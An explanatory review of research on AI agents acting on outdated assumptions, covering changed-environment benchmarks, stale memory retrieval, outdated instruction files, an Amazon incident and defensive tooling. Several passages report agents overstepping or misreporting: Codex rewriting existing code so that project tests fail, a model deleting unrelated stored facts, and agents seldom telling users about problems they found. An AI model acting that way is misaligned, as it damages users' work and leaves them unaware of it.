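In *When Successful Strategies Fail*, Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested seven newer models, including GPT-5.5, on command-line tasks. Their software found an assumption in a successful solution, such as that the agent could write to a certain folder, and changed the environment so that the assumption failed but the task was still possible. It made this change before the agent started, so the agent's outdated assumption came from training.

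On the easiest of three sets of tasks, GPT-5.5's success rate fell from 97.0% to 74.5%, and the average for all seven models fell from 84.1% to 53.4%. Singh and colleagues kept only changes that made the original solution fail, so these drops don't show how often a change would spoil an agent's ordinary work.

When the instructions described the change, agents recovered 72% of the loss on average. Without that description, agents that noticed a change didn't always revise their approach. GPT-5.5 and xAI's Grok-4.20 recognised that something was different in about the same share of runs, 80.6% and 80.0%, but GPT-5.5 revised its approach in 77.5% of runs and Grok-4.20 in only 47.1%. The weaker models tended to retry what had already failed. A description helps partly because it gives agents the diagnosis, the second of the four steps from mismatch to action, as well as alerting them to the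 change.

Training on changed environments helped here too. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, solved 11.1% of the changed tasks after ordinary training and 29.5% after training in which half the tasks were altered versions of the other half. It also did slightly better on unchanged tasks after the mixed training.

### Old memories beside new ones

An agent with a long-term memory may store several versions of a fact. *StaleBench* (Murshed, 2026) used 892 facts that had really changed, such as which team a cyclist rides for. If somebody asks for the current team, the old and new statements match the question about equally well. An ordinary similarity search ranked an outdated statement first for 53% of the test questions.

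Putting the current statement first doesn't solve the problem if older ones come with it. Murshed compared two memory systems that returned the same first result for all 468 test questions. One had overwritten the old versions and the other also returned them:

| What the model received | Correct answers, Qwen2.5 14B | Correct answers, GLM-4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Old versions removed, no dates | 98.3% | 97.9% |
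| Old versions included, no dates | 32.7% | 68.4% |
| Old versions included, with dates | 98.3% | 95.7% |

Dates almost eliminated the problem in Murshed's test but did little in the test by Cheng and colleagues, probably because Murshed's models had the new fact in their context and only had to pick the later date. The models in the other test had only the old fact, so they had to judge whether it might have changed and then check.

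Memory systems in use don't always show the model which facts are current. Murshed found that, in a sample of 150 facts, Graphiti usually marked replaced facts as no longer valid, but its default search didn't use the marks. When the search took them into account, the share of questions with a current fact in first place rose from 34.7% to 83.3%. Neither tested version of Mem0, another memory system, returned the dates between which a fact was valid. Deleting old facts is also risky. In a method that lets a model edit stored facts whenever a new one arrives, the smaller of two models deleted facts about people whom the new statement didn't mention.

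Murshed's facts contradict each other openly, but in the test by Chao and colleagues the assistant has to infer the conflict. For example, a user who cycles to work later mentions a broken leg, which implies that the cycling has stopped. The 400 scenarios include changes that affect the old fact directly, such as setting up utilities in a new city, and changes that affect it indirectly, such as the broken leg. The best model, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 55.2% overall.

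Its score depended heavily on the wording of the question. For direct changes, it gave the right answer 92% of the time when asked whether the old fact still held, but only 30% when the request took the old fact for granted, as in "Since the user rides a bike every day, can you create a maintenance plan?" For indirect changes, the figures were 69% and 14%. This is a serious weakness because people's requests are full of unchecked assumptions.

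Chao and colleagues also built a prototype that reviews old memories when new information arrives, including those the new information might affect indirectly. It marks each one as current, out of date or uncertain. With GPT-4o-mini as the underlying model, the prototype raised the overall score from 8.7% to 68.0%. It scored only 32% for direct changes and 43% for indirect ones when a request gave no hint that the old fact mattered.

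### Instructions that nobody updated

In the most recent experiments, Xu and Wu built 40 small Python projects in which the instruction file specified one convention, such as a way of recording messages, and the existing code used another. They asked two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code running Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Codex running OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol, to add a feature to each project.

The agents followed the file in 90.1% of their choices. Claude Code pointed out the conflict in 79 of 80 runs but usually followed the file anyway. Codex rewrote existing code to match the file in 20 of its 80 runs, and the project's original tests then failed in 17 of those runs.

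Xu and Wu attribute this to how the model receives the two sources. It receives the file as an instruction and the code as tool output. Developers train models to give tool output less authority so that text hidden in a web page can't take control of an agent. That training is sensible, but it also lets an old description of the code override the code itself.

They then added one sentence to the user's instructions, telling the agent to follow the existing code when it disagrees with the documentation and to report each conflict. The share of choices that matched the code rose from 4.2% to 91.4%, and the agents stopped rewriting existing code. The sentence is easy to add and worth including in most projects, but it assumes that the documentation is older than the code, as it was in every project in the test. A disagreement alone doesn't show which source is out of date, so if a team has just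 updated the documentation to replace an old convention, the sentence will make the agent keep using the old one.

A wrong file path is easier to detect than an outdated convention, because using the wrong path produces an error. In *When Instruction Files Go Stale*, Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues (2026) ran Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 on 22 repair tasks in three real projects, 732 runs in all. One project had moved some tests to a new folder, but a command in its instruction file still named the old one. The agents used the old folder in 78 of 80 runs.

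The error was easy to miss. The agents passed the command's output through a second program to shorten it, and because that program finished normally, the whole command counted as a success even though no tests had run. In 19 of Sonnet's 40 runs, the agent's first check of its repair tested nothing.

The agents nearly always recovered, fixing the bug in 79 of 80 runs with either the old command or a corrected one. Sonnet typically made 7.8 tool calls per run with the old command and 5.8 with the corrected one. No agent corrected the instruction file, so the next session would have the same problem. In another project, the outdated line gave the location of code that the tasks didn't need, and the agents ignored that line in all 84 runs.

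### Amazon's outdated wiki

In early March 2026, Amazon's shopping site had four serious incidents in a week, including a six-hour failure that kept customers from checking out. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) describes Financial Times and CNBC reports on internal documents. According to the Financial Times, a draft prepared for a meeting on the incidents named AI-assisted changes as a factor in a pattern going back months, but that reference was deleted before the meeting.

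Amazon disputes much of the coverage, but confirms that in one incident an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. It says none of the incidents involved code written by AI. It doesn't say which incident involved the wiki, so nobody outside the company can tell whether it was the six-hour failure.

Amazon also calls the cause of that incident "unrelated to AI", because its systems had let one team's mistake do more damage than it should have. That is a good reason to limit the damage a single change can do, but the tool's advice still contributed. The wiki was out of date, the tool drew a wrong conclusion from it, the engineer acted on that conclusion, and no safeguard contained the result. Human approval helps only if the person approving has information the agent lacks or checks the agent's sources.

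### Defences in agent tools

Some coding tools record the state of a file when the agent reads it and refuse an edit if the file has changed since. This version check requires little more of the agent than another read, though nobody seems to have published how many bad edits it prevents. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* supports applying the same rule to stored snapshots of a project. It describes a system that keeps a hash, a short value calculated from a file's contents, for every file the snapshot covers, and regenerates the snapshot if any hash differs. In a large project, calculating every hash for every search may take too long.

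Refusing edits to a changed file doesn't help when agents change different files. Suppose one agent renames a function and another adds a call to it under the old name. Each edit works alone, but together they break the program. *Aegis OS* (2026) gives each agent a private copy of the project. Before it accepts a changed file, it compares the agent's version with both the file the agent first received and the live file, and merges the changes. A test command can then catch the missing function before any live file changes. But a test command can go stale too, and if it runs no tests and reports success, Aegis OS would accept the broken program.

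Timestamps are easy to add and help a model choose between two versions of a fact. They are less reliable for deciding when to check a fact again, so it is better to leave that decision to ordinary software. The program that runs the agent can give each type of result a maximum age and remove or mark anything older before the model receives it.

The program should also enforce a fresh read before an irreversible step, such as a payment or a deletion, because general reminders to the model achieve so little. Lilienthal and Hong measured a shorter gap between the read and the action when one tool combined them, but their test doesn't show how many mistakes this prevents.

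Storing a plan's premises with it lets the program check only the facts that matter. *PACMI* (2026) applies a similar idea to memories by linking each one to the claims and decisions that rest on it, so that new evidence can invalidate the whole chain. Its test has 100 cases, each with a memory that supports a second, which supports a third. The prototype by Chao and colleagues is the best evidence that reviewing stored facts when new information arrives can help, although it reviews facts about a user, not the premises of a plan.

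As a last resort, an agent can ask the user. Gaia2 includes tasks that are impossible, contradictory or ambiguous, where the agent should ask for clarification, and GPT-5 at its high setting completed 51.9% of them. These tasks don't isolate expired premises, and nobody seems to have measured how much damage asking about one prevents. Agents often don't tell the user what they find. In 133 runs by Mehtiyev and colleagues where an agent used an outdated path, its final message mentioned the problem in only 21. Claude Code was much better at reporting conflicts in Xu and Wu's test, but it reported them after writing the code, and asking beforehand would have been more useful.

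### A database migration planned in the morning

Suppose a shop wants to move its customers' phone numbers into a new table. At 9.30 an agent reads the database's schema, which is the description of its tables and columns, and makes a plan with three steps:

1. Create a table called "contacts".
2. Copy the "phone" column of the customer table into it.
3. Delete the old column.

The user approves the plan and asks the agent to run it at 3 p.m. At 11.40 a colleague moves the country codes out of "phone" and into a new column. If the agent runs the plan unchanged, it will copy the numbers without their country codes. The codes will still be in the customer table, but any program that dials from the new table will get the numbers wrong.

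Other premises may have failed by then too:

| Premise at 9.30 | Situation at 3 p.m. | Version check on the schema | One-hour age limit | Question to a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Phone" holds complete numbers | The country codes are in another column | Caught | Caught | Caught if the agent asks the colleague |
| The table has 2 million rows, so copying takes 4 minutes | An import has raised this to 40 million | Missed | Caught | Caught if the person knows about the import |
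| No other program uses "phone" | The billing program started using it at noon | Missed | Caught only if the agent can search the billing code | Caught if the agent asks the billing team |
| The shop wants the old column deleted | A lawyer has asked the manager to keep it until January | Missed | Missed, because nobody wrote it down | Caught if the agent asks the manager |
| Last night's backup works | The file was damaged from the start | Missed | Missed if the agent only rereads the backup's status | Caught only if somebody has tried to restore it |

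The version check is the most reliable way to catch the colleague's change, because it doesn't depend on anyone's memory or on a guess about how often schemas change. But it would raise a false alarm if the colleague had only added a column for loyalty points. An agent that had stored "phone holds complete numbers" with its plan could see that the new column didn't affect that premise and carry on.

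The age limit covers more premises but less reliably. If the schema changes once in 40 working hours on average, there is a 13% chance that it changes between 9.30 and 3 p.m. Rereading anything more than an hour old reduces the risk to at most about 2.5%, and a 24-minute limit would reduce it to 1%. Locking the table from the last check until the migration ends would remove the remaining risk, if the database allows it. But copying 40 million rows would take about 80 minutes, a long time to lock a shop's customer table in the afternoon. The agent needs the new row count before it decides how to copy.

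A question works best when it includes what the agent has found, as in "Somebody moved the country codes to a new column at 11.40; should I copy both columns?" If the agent only asks "Shall I go ahead?", the user may approve the plan again on the basis of the same old facts. The agent should also ask the people who would know, because the user may not have heard about the billing program. A user who starts the job by typing "Run the migration we planned this morning" is taking the old plan for granted, and Gemini 3.1 Pro often accepted this kind of wording.

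The agent can make the remaining mistakes easier to fix by changing the order of the work. Creating the table and copying the numbers are easy to reverse, so it can do those at 3 p.m. and compare the copy with the original. It can then block access to the old column for a week before deleting it. If the billing program fails on the first evening, somebody can restore access in a minute without the damaged backup.
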